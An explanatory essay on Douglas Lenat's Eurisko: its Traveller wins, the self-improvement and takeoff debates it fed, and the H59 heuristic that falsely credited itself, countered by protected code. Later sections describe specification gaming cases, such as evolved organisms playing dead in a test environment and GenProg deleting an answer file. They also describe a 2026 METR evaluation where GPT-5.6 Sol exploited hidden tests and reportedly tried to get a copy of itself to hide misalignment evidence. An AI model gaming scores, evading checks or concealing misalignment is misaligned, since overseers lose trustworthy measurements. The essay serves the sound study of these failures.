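Many of the specific design rules from 1981 were useless in the second year, and the preference for armour over speed was now backwards. Lenat reports that most of Eurisko's general heuristics about the game remained valid, but he identifies only the "nearly extreme" rule. Eurisko used it to design a ship with practically no defences, which played a key role in the new fleet.

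That rule doesn't specify which extreme to approach, but it could still greatly reduce the number of designs to consider. If each of 50 parameters has ten possible values, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ships. Considering only one value near each end leaves 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, which is a tiny fraction of the original number but still far too many to simulate. Eurisko did not have to follow the rule strictly, and a completely unarmoured ship is at an extreme, not just near one.

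Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules only a week or so before the 1982 tournament, and that a week would not have been long enough to find a winning fleet the first time. This is the best evidence that something Eurisko learned in one problem helped it with another. But Lenat had also learned from the first tournament, and he estimated that he deserved 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%. The total computing time he reported rose by about 800 hours between the two papers, but he doesn't say how much of that went into the second fleet. Without this figure, or a run on the 1982 rules with the old heuristics removed, it is impossible to tell how much time those heuristics saved.

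### How the story changed

The best-known later version is in a 2009 *New Yorker* article by Malcolm Gladwell, which the forum thread *Rules and Game Conventions* quotes at length. In it, Lenat describes the 1981 fleet as an "astronomical number" of small boats with powerful weapons, no defence and no mobility, which sank as soon as anything hit them. This contradicts his papers, Johnson's article and the ship list. The 1982 fleet did have unarmoured ships, but they were very fast. Lenat was speaking more than 25 years later and had probably combined the two fleets. His early accounts are more reliable on this point because he wrote them within about two years of the first tournament and referred readers to a published list.

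Gladwell also says that Eurisko sank its own damaged ships in 1982 so that they wouldn't reduce the whole fleet's agility. Lenat had already told a version of this story in a 1983 paper, so it wasn't a late invention. The paper describes a ship that fired on itself when damaged as one of the loopholes opened by the new rules, but doesn't claim that any ship did so in the tournament. At least one later reader of the rulebooks has objected that ships could fire only on the enemy. The 1982 ship list might help settle this, but *Note to Self* reports an unsuccessful search for it.

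Johnson's article is the earliest source for another popular claim, that the organisers asked Lenat not to return and threatened to end the tournaments if he won again. Lenat was still looking forward to the 1983 competition in the revised version of his main paper, which he completed in October 1982, three months after the second win. The organisers could have made the request afterwards, but the story rests on Lenat's word. It has also been exaggerated in retelling, with one commenter on the LessWrong post *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* claiming that the organisers banned him.

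The first win was also less of a national championship than Lenat and Johnson suggest. According to *Note to Self*, the United States had three Traveller TCS tournaments in 1981, with no play-off between the winners. Martin Misciagna won in New Jersey and Mike Moline in Wisconsin, both with conventional fleets.

### Loopholes in a rulebook

Lenat wrote that Eurisko had found anomalies in the rules and accidental interactions between them, and that little of this was likely to apply to real ships. His clearest example involves the rule for casualties. A hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100, and 82 became 10. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. No ship in the circulating list has a crew of 101, but the main class has 131, which a first hit would also reduce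 to 100, so the fleet may have used a variant of the trick.

Lenat had entered the tournament to win, so he didn't consider exploiting loopholes a fault. Whether it counts as specification gaming depends partly on whose intentions one considers. He thought Eurisko had an advantage because it lacked common sense. Human players borrowed ideas that work in real life and built the kind of reasonable fleets the game's designers expected. Eurisko had few assumptions about what a good fleet should look like, and it was exploring rules that people had not yet studied thoroughly.

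The runner-up in 1981 makes this explanation less convincing. His fleet was similar but less extreme, and nothing in Lenat's account suggests that he had a program like Eurisko, so a person could evidently find the main idea. The lifeboat and the ship designed to kill it are better evidence of what Eurisko added, since Lenat found neither in any other player's fleet.

The LessWrong post goes further and suggests that Lenat's win reveals more about the game than about Eurisko, because any program that simulated enough battles might have found a winning fleet. The post proposes testing this by giving the same problem to ordinary machine-learning and genetic programming methods. If those methods failed, that would be evidence that Eurisko had something they lacked.

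## The case for Eurisko as a precedent

Eurisko would have been unusual even if an ordinary search program could have won at Traveller, because the same program also worked on mathematics, microchips and its own rules. The case for it as a precedent is that it worked in several fields, changed its own methods, and beat people at a task that was new to it. Its admirers concluded that a program could improve itself, and some thought that a better program of the same kind might keep improving until it surpassed people.

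### Drexler's team of human and machine

Drexler made an early version of this case for a wide audience in *Engines of Creation* (1986). His chapter on thinking machines distinguishes technical AI, which would design and build things, from social AI, which would hold conversations and pass for a person. He cared more about technical AI because he expected engineering software to speed up the arrival of nanotechnology. He argued that such software would go from helping engineers with their designs to producing its own, and cited Eurisko as a program that had begun to do this.

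Drexler presented the Traveller victory as joint work by a human and an AI, and he repeated Lenat's estimate that the program deserved 40% of the credit. This interpretation is modest because it doesn't require the program to get better at improving itself. A program can make engineers faster even if an expert has to correct it every morning.

### "A few big wins"

The Extropians were discussing Eurisko by the end of 1996. One member was impressed by a description of the program and suggested that its code might contain "a shortcut to creativity". Yudkowsky, who was relying on popular accounts, identified it as Eurisko and outlined it correctly, but said he had been unable to find out how Lenat coded the heuristics. The next day, Hanson, who later argued against Yudkowsky's view of Eurisko, mentioned that he had a printout of the source code somewhere. He said it was not "especially transparent",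 but didn't mention having run it.

In September 1998, Yudkowsky described the history of AI as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". The wins he listed were Hearsay II, a program for understanding speech; David Marr's theory of vision; neural networks; Copycat, a program that solves analogies; and Eurisko. He inferred that a seed AI would also develop in sudden jumps, with bottlenecks between them.

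Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, replied that if a handful of insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, someone could write them all on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this was plainly untrue, he thought most progress must come from many small insights that take years to accumulate. He added that Lenat had drawn this lesson from Eurisko, and asked how anyone could read Lenat's writing on Cyc and get a different impression.

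Yudkowsky responded by writing the page of insights. For Eurisko, he listed the insight that heuristics general enough for any domain "can apply to the domain of heuristics and improve themselves". He compared these insights to general relativity, which takes two sentences to state and years to understand. He argued that Lenat was wrong about Cyc, having succeeded with one big insight and then failed with many smaller ones.

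The comparison with relativity explains why reading the page wouldn't make someone an expert, but it also supports part of Hanson's argument, because the two sentences are useful only to someone who already knows a lot of physics. Similarly, Lenat had the basic idea for Eurisko in 1976 but needed years to find a way of storing heuristics that made it work. The criticism of Cyc is also weaker than it seems, because Eurisko may have needed more knowledge even if Cyc was the wrong way to supply it.

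Another member, Peter McCluskey, denied that Hearsay II, Copycat and Eurisko were big wins, and wrote that if the Singularity depended on advances like these, it would take about a century for the average person to notice. Another, John Clark, asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but the rate of discovering them rose astronomically. For recursive self-improvement, that rate matters more than the size of the insights, because a program that makes only small discoveries could still take off if each one helped it make the next ones sooner.

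Eurisko had a limited role in Yudkowsky's forecast. He used it as evidence that AI research advances in jumps, which is a claim about researchers and not about how a program grows once it can modify itself. When Hanson asked what he based his growth predictions on, Yudkowsky answered that he had designed the AI and was predicting from its design. He expected its main obstacles to be forming symbols and then designing its own architecture, after which it would reach human intelligence and quickly pass it. Eurisko never successfully changed its own control loops, so it provides no evidence about what happens once an AI can design its own architecture.

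### From popular accounts to Lenat's papers

By July 1999, Yudkowsky was treating Eurisko as a model for new software. He asked the Extropians whether the next advance in programming languages was more important than "a EURISKO-like reusable AI core". In reply, one person on the list regretted that Lenat had moved to Cyc. They thought he might have built a system that learned common sense from experience, as babies do, if he had kept working on Eurisko.

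Yudkowsky emailed Lenat but got no response. On 7 December 1999, Yudkowsky announced that he had "The Nature of Heuristics", and the next day he told the list that he did not have the 1983 article. In a follow-up message, he reported finding both sequels, including the 1983 article, in the same package, along with Lenat and Brown's paper. He thought they might make the source code unnecessary. He therefore had Lenat's own account of Eurisko's results, including the modest ones from mathematics, before he wrote his main design documents.

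The documents from 2000 to 2002 treat self-improvement as one part of a much larger design. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which takes its theory of intelligence from his *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, warns that self-improvement, extra hardware and the speed of transistors could quickly carry an AI far past the human level. Yudkowsky therefore ruled out safety measures that work only while the AI's intelligence is limited. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) divides a mind into five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

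Yudkowsky's plan of August 2001 also put other work before self-improvement. His first milestone for a seed AI was that its parts should work in isolation. The second was that they should work together to produce one "choreographed" thought, which the designers would plan in advance. Neither milestone requires a program to modify itself. Eurisko was a precedent for one part of this design, but Yudkowsky was not proposing to build a larger Eurisko and wait for it to become intelligent.

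The best-known praise of Eurisko came several years later. The 2009 post *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* quoted Yudkowsky, without a date, as calling it "[maybe] the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built". He wrote this in his November 2008 essay "Recursion, Magic", which became a chapter in the published version of his debate with Hanson about how suddenly AI might advance. The essay also says that Eurisko ran out of steam. Neither this praise nor his 1999 remark about the record in seed AI implies that the program came close to a takeoff.

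### How well the three claims hold up

**Eurisko worked in several fields.** By Lenat's own account, only two of its eight fields yielded both valuable concepts and useful new heuristics. The general heuristics and the machinery for running them carried over from one field to another, which is what Yudkowsky meant by a reusable core, but Lenat had to enter the knowledge of each field by hand. Eurisko's methods could therefore be general even though it could not enter a new field on its own.

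**Eurisko changed its own methods.** This is the best supported of the three claims, at least for heuristics and slots. The clearest example is R26, which produced a more efficient version of itself. In the 2009 discussion, a critic, rwallace, objected that the program's self-improvements were trivial and that Lenat could easily have made them by hand. Even if that is true, it does not refute the claim that a program can make useful changes to its own rules. But it does make those changes less valuable, because they would only have saved Lenat some time.

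He also argued that the Traveller wins were successes in machine learning, not self-improvement. He wanted to see a program develop "a substantial, nontrivial body of code" that was useful outside games. Eurisko improved a few Lisp functions, but these changes fall well short of his standard. Another commenter replied that Eurisko had applied what it learned in 1981 to the changed rules of 1982. This is a good answer to the idea that Eurisko learned only one game, although Lenat had also learned from the first tournament.

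**It beat people at a task that was new to it.** The wins are on public record, but Lenat was part of the team. Johnson's 1984 profile is generally admiring, but he wrote only that Eurisko "arguably" showed the rudiments of learning from experience, and that it found its design principles with some help from Lenat. The tournaments show that a person with Eurisko could beat people without it, but not how Eurisko would have done alone or how Lenat would have done with a simpler simulator.

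### Self-modification and compounding

Even if all three claims are true, they show only that a program can improve some of its own methods, not that its gains compound.

A simple model shows the difference. Suppose a program starts with *n* useful heuristics, and each useful heuristic leads on average to *r* more. The total is then

*n* + *nr* + *nr*² + *nr*³ + …

If *r* is less than 1, each generation is smaller than the one before and the total approaches *n*/(1 − *r*). Starting with 50 heuristics and an *r* of 0.5, the program would end up with 100. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The program modifies itself in both cases, and an observer who saw only the first few changes might be unable to tell which case it was. The model leaves out differences in quality between heuristics. A single heuristic that made all the others more productive could raise *r*, and this possibility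 most interested the planners of seed AI.

Lenat's published totals are not enough to estimate *r* because they don't record which new heuristics led to other useful ones. Faster discoveries later in a run would also be a sign of compounding, but Lenat doesn't say when in the mathematics run Eurisko found each valuable heuristic. The variants of H1 in the March 1981 log show that the program could produce a chain of self-modifications without any gain in ability.

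The LessWrong wiki later called Eurisko "one of the first recursively self-improving systems". That is fair if "recursively" means only that its rules could improve rules, but nobody has shown that its gains compounded. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, notes that the idea of a system that learns and improves itself indefinitely had come to be called the "bootstrap fallacy", and that attempts to build one had failed for half a century. This history doesn't prove that *r* must stay below 1, but anyone who expects a takeoff needs more evidence than the existence of a program that rewrites its own rules.

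### Should Lenat have worried about a takeoff?

At least one person who followed the SL4 list remembered, more than twenty years later, Yudkowsky warning that Lenat should have seen a non-zero chance of a hard takeoff when he first ran Eurisko. A recollection that old is weak evidence of exactly what Yudkowsky wrote around 2000, but the argument is easy to reconstruct. Nobody had run such a program before, so nobody had measured how strongly its improvements would compound. A person who doesn't know whether *r* is above or below 1 should not rule out a takeoff, and if a takeoff could destroy humanity, even a small probability matters.

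In the 2009 discussion of reimplementing Eurisko, Yudkowsky similarly wrote that he did not know the space of self-modifying programs very well, and that anything even marginally more impressive than earlier attempts had a "noticeable subjective probability" of ending in disaster.

This argument's weakness is that it doesn't establish how large the probability should be. Lenat knew how few of the program's heuristics were any good and how much it depended on him to remove the bad ones. Its knowledge was limited to a few narrow fields he had described to it, so even rapid improvement at designing fleets would not have made it competent at anything else. These facts justified a very low estimate, but not zero, and they would be less reassuring about a later program that had more knowledge and needed less supervision.

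### The dispute over reimplementing Eurisko

In 2009, *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* proposed that LessWrong's programmers write an open-source version of the program. As far as the poster knew, nobody had seriously tried to confirm Lenat's results in almost thirty years. The poster asked whether Eurisko might be another Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people around it.

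Yudkowsky opposed the project. Ten years earlier he had asked the Extropians for an electronic copy of Eurisko's source code, but now he was glad Lenat had not published it. He argued that Friendly AI, his name for AI that reliably benefits people, would need to modify itself precisely, which requires a precise theory of the intelligence doing the modifying. Eurisko belonged to a different approach, in which programmers throw together whatever works until the system becomes smart enough to take off. He said this approach would lead to "shattered planets" if people followed it far enough, though he considered Eurisko only a first step.

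Some commenters agreed. One argued that any progress towards general AI was harmful unless progress on Friendly AI matched it, even if general AI was still a century away. Another had once thought improvised systems worth studying, but had decided people could learn almost nothing from them about the careful methods Friendly AI would need. Others thought experiments had to come first, and one pointed out that people built working aeroplanes before they had a complete theory of flight.

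The main objection from rwallace was that fear of AI was itself dangerous. He argued that humanity could not survive indefinitely on one planet with dwindling resources, and that it needed better software to manage the complexity of more advanced technology. He suggested that a young researcher might have gained a crucial insight by rebuilding Eurisko, but had perhaps given up the idea for fear of blowing up the world. He considered strongly recursive self-improvement imaginary, but said that progress had been stifled before.

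One commenter broke this argument into six conditions and assigned a probability to each. The estimates included a 10% chance that someone working on general AI would be crucial to the necessary breakthroughs, and a 1% chance that safety concerns would put such people off. Multiplying all six gave about 1 in 50,000. The method is useful for exposing hidden assumptions, but the probabilities were guesses, and the commenter did not apply it to the danger of a new Eurisko. That danger also depends on several conditions, since someone has to rebuild the program, extend it well beyond what Lenat achieved, get its improvements to compound, and fail to stop it in time.

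A commenter called asciilifeform challenged Lenat's claims, which both sides of this exchange had accepted. He was surprised that Yudkowsky accepted them when, he believed, nobody but Lenat had seen even a fragment of the source code, and he suspected a "mechanical Turk", a supposed machine with a person hidden inside. He was wrong about the code, since Hanson had reported having a printout in 1996. But his suspicion still creates a difficulty for Yudkowsky, because if most of Eurisko's success was Lenat's, rebuilding it would be fairly safe and would also show that the precedent was weaker than people thought.

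Yudkowsky could answer that he was objecting to a direction of research, not to the power of one old program, but this makes the objection very broad. Another participant remarked that computing in general was also a first step on the same path, and that Eurisko didn't seem to deserve special mention. Singling it out requires believing that its way of changing heuristics was closer to a takeoff than other AI research was, and the published results don't establish this.

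As a compromise, one commenter suggested a program that would work only on mathematics and on itself, and would output only proofs. Critics replied that people could adapt a successful version to less restricted fields. The proposal's defender answered that this was an argument against working on any kind of AI, and added that the program would return to its original state after each run. The reset would make the program safer, but it would also stop it from carrying better heuristics from one problem to the next, which Eurisko had done between the two tournaments.

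## The heuristic that credited itself

A program that reuses its heuristics on new problems benefits only if it keeps the right ones. Eurisko relied on Lenat's morning checks and on each heuristic's Worth, a score out of 1000, to decide which to keep. One of the first heuristics it wrote, which Lenat labels H59, soon reached a Worth of 999 without doing anything useful. Lenat describes the case in one paragraph of his 1983 paper, and it later became a standard example of an AI system corrupting its own score.

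### How H59 reached 999

The score excited Lenat, who examined the rule and at first couldn't see what was so good about it. He then monitored it as it ran and found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

In Johnson's slightly different account, the rule looked for the new concepts with the highest Worth and put its own name in their MyCreator slots, which recorded who or what made each unit. At first these slots all contained Lenat's name, but as Eurisko worked, more and more of them named a heuristic. Lenat kept such records partly so that the program could learn from them, for example by finding patterns in everything a new heuristic had produced. Besides raising its own rating, H59 therefore put false entries into data that other rules might use.

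Lenat's paper doesn't give the formula for updating Worth, so this example uses an invented one. Suppose every heuristic starts at 500. Each good result credited to a heuristic raises its Worth by a tenth of the gap between its Worth and 1000, and each bad result lowers its Worth by a tenth. A heuristic with a hit rate of 20% then drifts towards 200, where its gains and losses balance. H59 adds itself to a conjecture's credits only after Eurisko has rated it as good, so H59 never loses Worth for a bad conjecture.

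| Results credited so far | Average Worth with a 20% hit rate | Worth of a rule that claims only successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 10 | 305 | 826 |
| 20 | 236 | 939 |
| 40 | 204 | 993 |
| 60 | 201 | 999 |

Eurisko's real formula may have been quite different, but any formula that rewards the listed discoverers without checking the list would favour H59. Since Eurisko tended to run heuristics with high Worth and to generalise those with good records, H59 could have taken running time from better rules and become the model for new ones, though Lenat doesn't report that either happened.

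Lenat noticed H59 because its score was so extreme. A rule that did some real work and received a moderate amount of false credit would have been harder to spot. Under the invented formula, a heuristic with a true hit rate of 20% that was also credited with one of its neighbours' successes for every attempt of its own would appear to have a hit rate of 60%. Its Worth would settle near 600, which would not have looked suspicious. We therefore can't infer much from Lenat's discovery of H59 about how much false credit there was in the rest of the program.

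### The protected layer

Lenat found it "particularly difficult to prevent this generic type of finessing". One safeguard would be to check that a heuristic had run during the task that produced a conjecture. But Eurisko's rules had access to all of its code, so they could change both the check and the records it relied on. If the program generated enough variants of a rule and one disabled the check by chance, that variant would end up with the highest Worth.

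*Specification Gaming Examples*, a catalogue of AI systems that exploited their objectives, describes digital organisms that defeated a safeguard in this way. A researcher wanted to limit how fast the organisms copied themselves, so after each mutation he measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and "play dead" there. When he randomised the inputs to make the test environment harder to recognise, they evolved to copy faster only some of the time, which let some of them pass the test.

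Lenat reasoned that Eurisko's rules could disable a safeguard, though he doesn't claim that any did, so he added a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify. He doesn't specify what it contained. Protecting the code that calculated Worth would not have been enough, because H59 only had to give that code false data. The protected layer must also have controlled or checked the authorship records.

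The disadvantage was that Eurisko could no longer improve this layer. Lenat lost little, since the program had never managed to improve its control code, but the loss would be more serious for a seed AI.

### The rule against machine-made rules

Lenat considered a second bug even stranger. During what he calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko eliminated it early on, which solved the problem. In some retellings it was the first to be eliminated, but Lenat wrote "one of the first", so Eurisko may have eliminated a few others before it.

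The rule was mostly right, since most machine-made heuristics were poor. But following it without exceptions would also have destroyed the good ones, such as the improved version of R26 and the lessons from the failure of H12′, and Lenat admits that he was lucky.

Protecting the scoring code would not have prevented this, because heuristics had to be able to delete other heuristics, or the program would have filled up with bad ones. A better safeguard was to limit how much influence an untested rule could have, as Eurisko did with the rules it wrote after H12′ failed. Lenat doesn't say whether the same precaution applied during the experiment.

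### Yudkowsky's reading in 2001

In June 2001, Yudkowsky quoted both of Lenat's paragraphs in full in *Creating Friendly AI*, under the heading "Wireheading 2". A system wireheads when it raises its own reward signal directly instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. The word comes from 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their brains through implanted electrodes, and neglected food and sleep.

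Yudkowsky called the problem of a self-modifying system damaging or exploiting its own goals "literally the oldest problem in Friendly AI". He added that this problem and Lenat's solution arguably marked the beginning of the field, just as Eurisko arguably marked the beginning of seed AI. So by 2001 the program's best-known admirer was treating it as a warning as well as a precedent.

"Wireheading" is a loose description of both episodes. The rule against machine-made rules gained nothing when Eurisko followed it. H59 did raise its own score, by adding its name to other heuristics' best discoveries, but Eurisko as a whole had no single reward to maximise. H59 succeeded because of a failure in credit assignment, the process of deciding which parts of a system deserve reward for a result.

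Yudkowsky agreed that sealing off the goal system had worked for Eurisko, and thought it would probably work in the early stages of any AI. He didn't think it could work in the long term. His designs assume that people can't forcibly constrain an AI far more intelligent than they are, and a mature AI would also need to improve its own goal system.

He proposed keeping the ban on changes to the goal system but enforcing it differently. If a modification explicitly referred to the goal system, the AI would treat it as possibly problematic and try to predict the consequences. If it couldn't predict far enough ahead, it would leave the goal system alone, because its programmers had told it that such changes were likely to be very undesirable and it had accepted this as knowledge. As its predictions improved, it could make exceptions to the ban. Lenat's protection did not depend on anything Eurisko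 knew and could not become more flexible as the program learned.

Yudkowsky explained why a sufficiently far-sighted AI would not want to corrupt its goals. Suppose an AI estimates that a subgoal has a 90% chance of serving the larger goal behind it. Changing the stored figure to 100% would make the AI divert time and resources from its other goals to the subgoal, so an AI that foresaw this would reject the change. He emphasised that subgoals have no "independent decisive power", because a higher-level process chooses every action by its expected contribution to the AI's ultimate goals.

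Eurisko had no such process. Its heuristics acted whenever their conditions applied and their turn came to run, and nothing checked whether H59's edits served the program's overall purpose. Lenat could not have added Yudkowsky's remedy to Eurisko, because it required an AI with a different architecture and much more foresight.

Even in such an AI, the ban might miss a rule like H59, which altered a record of authorship and didn't explicitly refer to a goal system. The AI would have to work out that the record affected Worth. The ban would also have to cover changes to itself, because it would be part of the knowledge the AI could revise. Protected code avoids both problems as long as the AI can't get past the protection, so Lenat's solution is more practical for a program like Eurisko.

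The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reached a similar conclusion about protected code in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014). He expected this protection to work for systems below human level but to backfire with superintelligent ones, which might break the security, gain access through someone else, or pressure their designers. He considered wireheading unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain level of ability.

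### From Lenat's paragraph to the lists

Yampolskiy also wrote that examples of wireheading by machines were very rare, and both of his came from Eurisko. One was H59, as retold in 2008 by Steve Omohundro, who called it a "parasite" rule. In the other, Lenat supposedly describes coming in to find that Eurisko had shut itself down overnight. The program had begun to rate avoiding errors as highly as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing.

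Yampolskiy attributes this second quotation to Lenat's 1983 paper on Eurisko, but it isn't there. It may be a genuine recollection from somewhere else. A LessWrong commenter tells a similar story and adds that Lenat stopped the shutdowns with code the program couldn't access. In the 1983 paper, Lenat introduces protected code in response to H59, so the commenter may have combined two anecdotes.

H59 entered the AI safety lists through Johnson's article. Stuart Armstrong repeated Johnson's account almost word for word in *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, a LessWrong post published decades later. The passage begins with a separate bug, in which heuristics kept triggering themselves in an infinite loop, although his heading mentions only claiming credit. One commenter looked into the post's examples, objected to two, and reported that the rest checked out. For Eurisko, this can only have meant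 that the story matched the published accounts, since nobody could rerun the program.

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, later combined several such collections into a master list, which she introduced in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. The list's entry on H59 cites Johnson, credits Catherine Olsson and Armstrong for the example, and describes a "game-playing agent" that gains points by falsely naming itself as the author of valuable items. But H59 was a heuristic, and neither Lenat nor Johnson connects it with playing a game. If Lenat numbered his heuristics in order, H59 probably predates the Traveller work, since the three he added for that game were H61 to H63.

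The lists have made the anecdote better known without adding evidence for it. Even Johnson's version probably came from Lenat, the program's author, so everything known about H59 seems to depend on his account.

### Whether the Traveller fleets belong on the list

The master list has another Eurisko entry, for the fleets that exploited loopholes in the Traveller rules. Its example, "a very large number of stationary and defenseless ships", matches neither fleet, and neither does Gladwell's account.

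The fleets are also doubtful examples of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Krakovna's earlier post refers to the human designer's intent and limits the list to behaviour that is clearly a hack. Lenat had entered to win, and Eurisko's fleets did what he intended.

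The best argument for including them is that the game's designers also had intentions, and they changed the rules after the first win much as a programmer might correct a faulty reward function. But the designers didn't set Eurisko's objective; they ran a competition, where players normally expect to be allowed any legal strategy.

*Specification Gaming Examples* includes an evolved algorithm for landing aircraft that created forces so large that the simulator mistook them for zero and gave it a perfect score. That score would mislead anyone who wanted to land a real aircraft. Similarly, if Lenat had been designing ships for a navy, Eurisko would have been gaming the specification when it exploited loopholes in the rules. He was trying to win a game, so the fleets don't belong on the list. H59 does belong there, because Lenat meant Worth to measure usefulness and the rule gained Worth without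 being useful.

### Selection without intent

H59 need not have had a purpose to do what Lenat described, though Johnson wrote that it "had learned how to cheat". Eurisko generated many heuristics, they could alter the records that determined their scores, and the program favoured those with high scores. Under these conditions, any rule that happened to inflate its own score would do well. This argument would hold even if Lenat had misremembered the details of H59.

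The master list includes similar behavior by other programs, such as GenProg, which repairs faulty software by trying random changes and keeping those that score well. In one test, the score depended on comparing the repaired program's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg produced a version that deleted the file and output nothing, so the comparison found no differences.

We can't tell from Lenat's paragraph how often this happens. He describes one self-crediting rule in a program that wrote hundreds of heuristics, and although he refers to a "generic type", he doesn't say how many others he found. He also doesn't say which heuristic produced H59, or how.

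H59 is also a poor guide to more capable agents. It had no model of Lenat or of the scoring system, so it couldn't plan an exploit or hide one. An agent with such a model could cheat more effectively, or it might understand what its designers wanted and choose not to cheat. H59 provides no evidence about which is more likely.

### Cheating in a 2026 evaluation

Evaluators now face a version of Lenat's problem with much more capable systems. In June 2026, METR (2026), which tests AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model can complete half the time.

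METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate of the model's ability therefore depended mostly on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

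| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't regard any of them as robust. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR instead used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Lenat also needed evidence other than the score, and he found it by watching what H59 did.

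The two cases have different causes. H59's score affected its future in Eurisko, but METR was measuring a model that OpenAI had already trained, so selection on METR's scores can't explain the cheating. METR attributes the cheating partly to the model's own tendencies and says that prompts and task wording can also affect the rate. Unlike H59, GPT-5.6 Sol could also reason about its situation. METR observed substantial reasoning about the test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

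METR's account is much more detailed than Lenat's, but it isn't fully independent. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was open enough to detect. It approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its written chain of thought, since that could pressure the model to hide its intentions. A future model that misbehaved much less might worry METR more, because training could have taught it to evade monitoring. Lenat had the same difficulty with any safeguard his rules could reach, because rewarding a system for passing a check can improve its behaviour but can also favour ways of getting around the check.

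## Why Eurisko stopped improving

Lenat's protected code dealt with rules like H59 that gave themselves false credit, but it couldn't improve the other rules. He later blamed the slowdown of AM and Eurisko on a shortage of good heuristics, then on the way the programs stored their ideas, and finally on their lack of knowledge about the ordinary world, but not on faulty scores. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko lacked the understanding that human programmers use to judge which changes are worth trying. Each explanation implies a different remedy, so anyone planning a self-improving AI would want to know which was right.

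### What ran dry, and when

Lenat's 1983 paper describes several smaller failures but doesn't report that Eurisko as a whole had stalled. In one run, the program gave fleet design its own agenda, ran out of things to try, and after some days merged what was left back into its general agenda for games. In mathematics it found no powerful heuristics specific to the subject. Its new concepts in all fields were often equivalent to old ones, and Lenat had to give it a quick way to recognise duplicates. General methods such as generate-and-test (producing candidates and checking each one) rarely led to anything useful.

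A field that had stopped yielding results could become productive again, as fleet design did when the Traveller organisers changed their rules for 1982. Microchips were still productive when Lenat finished the paper in October 1982. Eurisko had spent about ten times as much computing time on them as on fleets, and about one in 500 plausible devices was interesting. Lenat planned to concentrate on chips next.

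AM's decline is better documented than Eurisko's because Lenat tracked AM's hit rate. He published no such figures for Eurisko, so we cannot tell when its discoveries slowed or whether they slowed in every field at once.

Work on Eurisko ended because Lenat moved to another project. His short 1989 article *When Will Machines Learn?* dates his work on AM and Eurisko to 1975–1984, and he began Cyc in 1984. He changed projects within about two years of finishing the 1983 paper, but some later accounts blur this timing. *Some documents on AM and EURISKO*, a blog post from Paraprogramming Dispatches, puts the start of Cyc in the early 1990s, which would leave time for Eurisko to have run for years without results after the paper.

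The best evidence for a real limit is Lenat's own judgement, which he published in 1987. He had watched the program every day, but by 1987 he was also running Cyc, and a limit that only common-sense knowledge could remove was a good argument for that project.

### Short programs and long heuristics

Lenat's first explanation, in his dissertation, was that AM couldn't invent new heuristics for the subjects it discovered. Lenat and Brown proposed a different explanation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, a 1983 conference paper that they expanded into a journal article in 1984. They asked why AM had succeeded at all, and why the same method had worked so badly on heuristics.

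"Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work" (Lenat and Brown, 1984) argued that AM had been searching through short Lisp programs, many of which happened to define mathematical ideas, rather than through the ideas themselves. Lenat's notes on AM (1982) similarly describe creating and testing tiny Lisp programs as a fundamental source of its power. Lenat had begun AM as a thesis on automatic programming.

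His example is SetOfSets, the concept of a set whose members are all sets. AM stored it as a test that any object *s* would either pass or fail:

`(λ (s) (AND (Apply* (Defn Set) s) (EVERY s (Defn Set))))`

The first part checks that *s* is a set, and the second checks that every member of *s* is a set. To generalise the concept, AM could replace "Set" with "List" in both places. It could do this without any information about what either word meant. AM treated the new code as the definition of a related concept, created a unit for that concept, and might later look for examples of it.

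Other small changes to the same code also make sense. Only the first change in this table is Lenat's, and the rest are illustrations.

| Change to the code | Concept it defines |
|---|---|
| Replace Set with List in both tests | Lists whose items are all lists |
| Replace Set with List in the first test only | Lists whose items are all sets |
| Replace Set with List in the second test only | Sets whose members are all lists |
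| Remove the second test | Sets |
| Remove the first test | Any collection whose members are all sets |

Not all of these are interesting, but none is nonsense. Lisp grew out of mathematical work on functions, so it can express many common mathematical ideas in a line or two. If useful ideas have short definitions, a program can find many of them by making small changes almost blindly.

AM lost this advantage as it built new concepts out of old ones. The definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to them were much less likely to produce anything useful. This would explain why the heuristics Lenat added by hand had barely raised the hit rate, a result his original explanation didn't predict.

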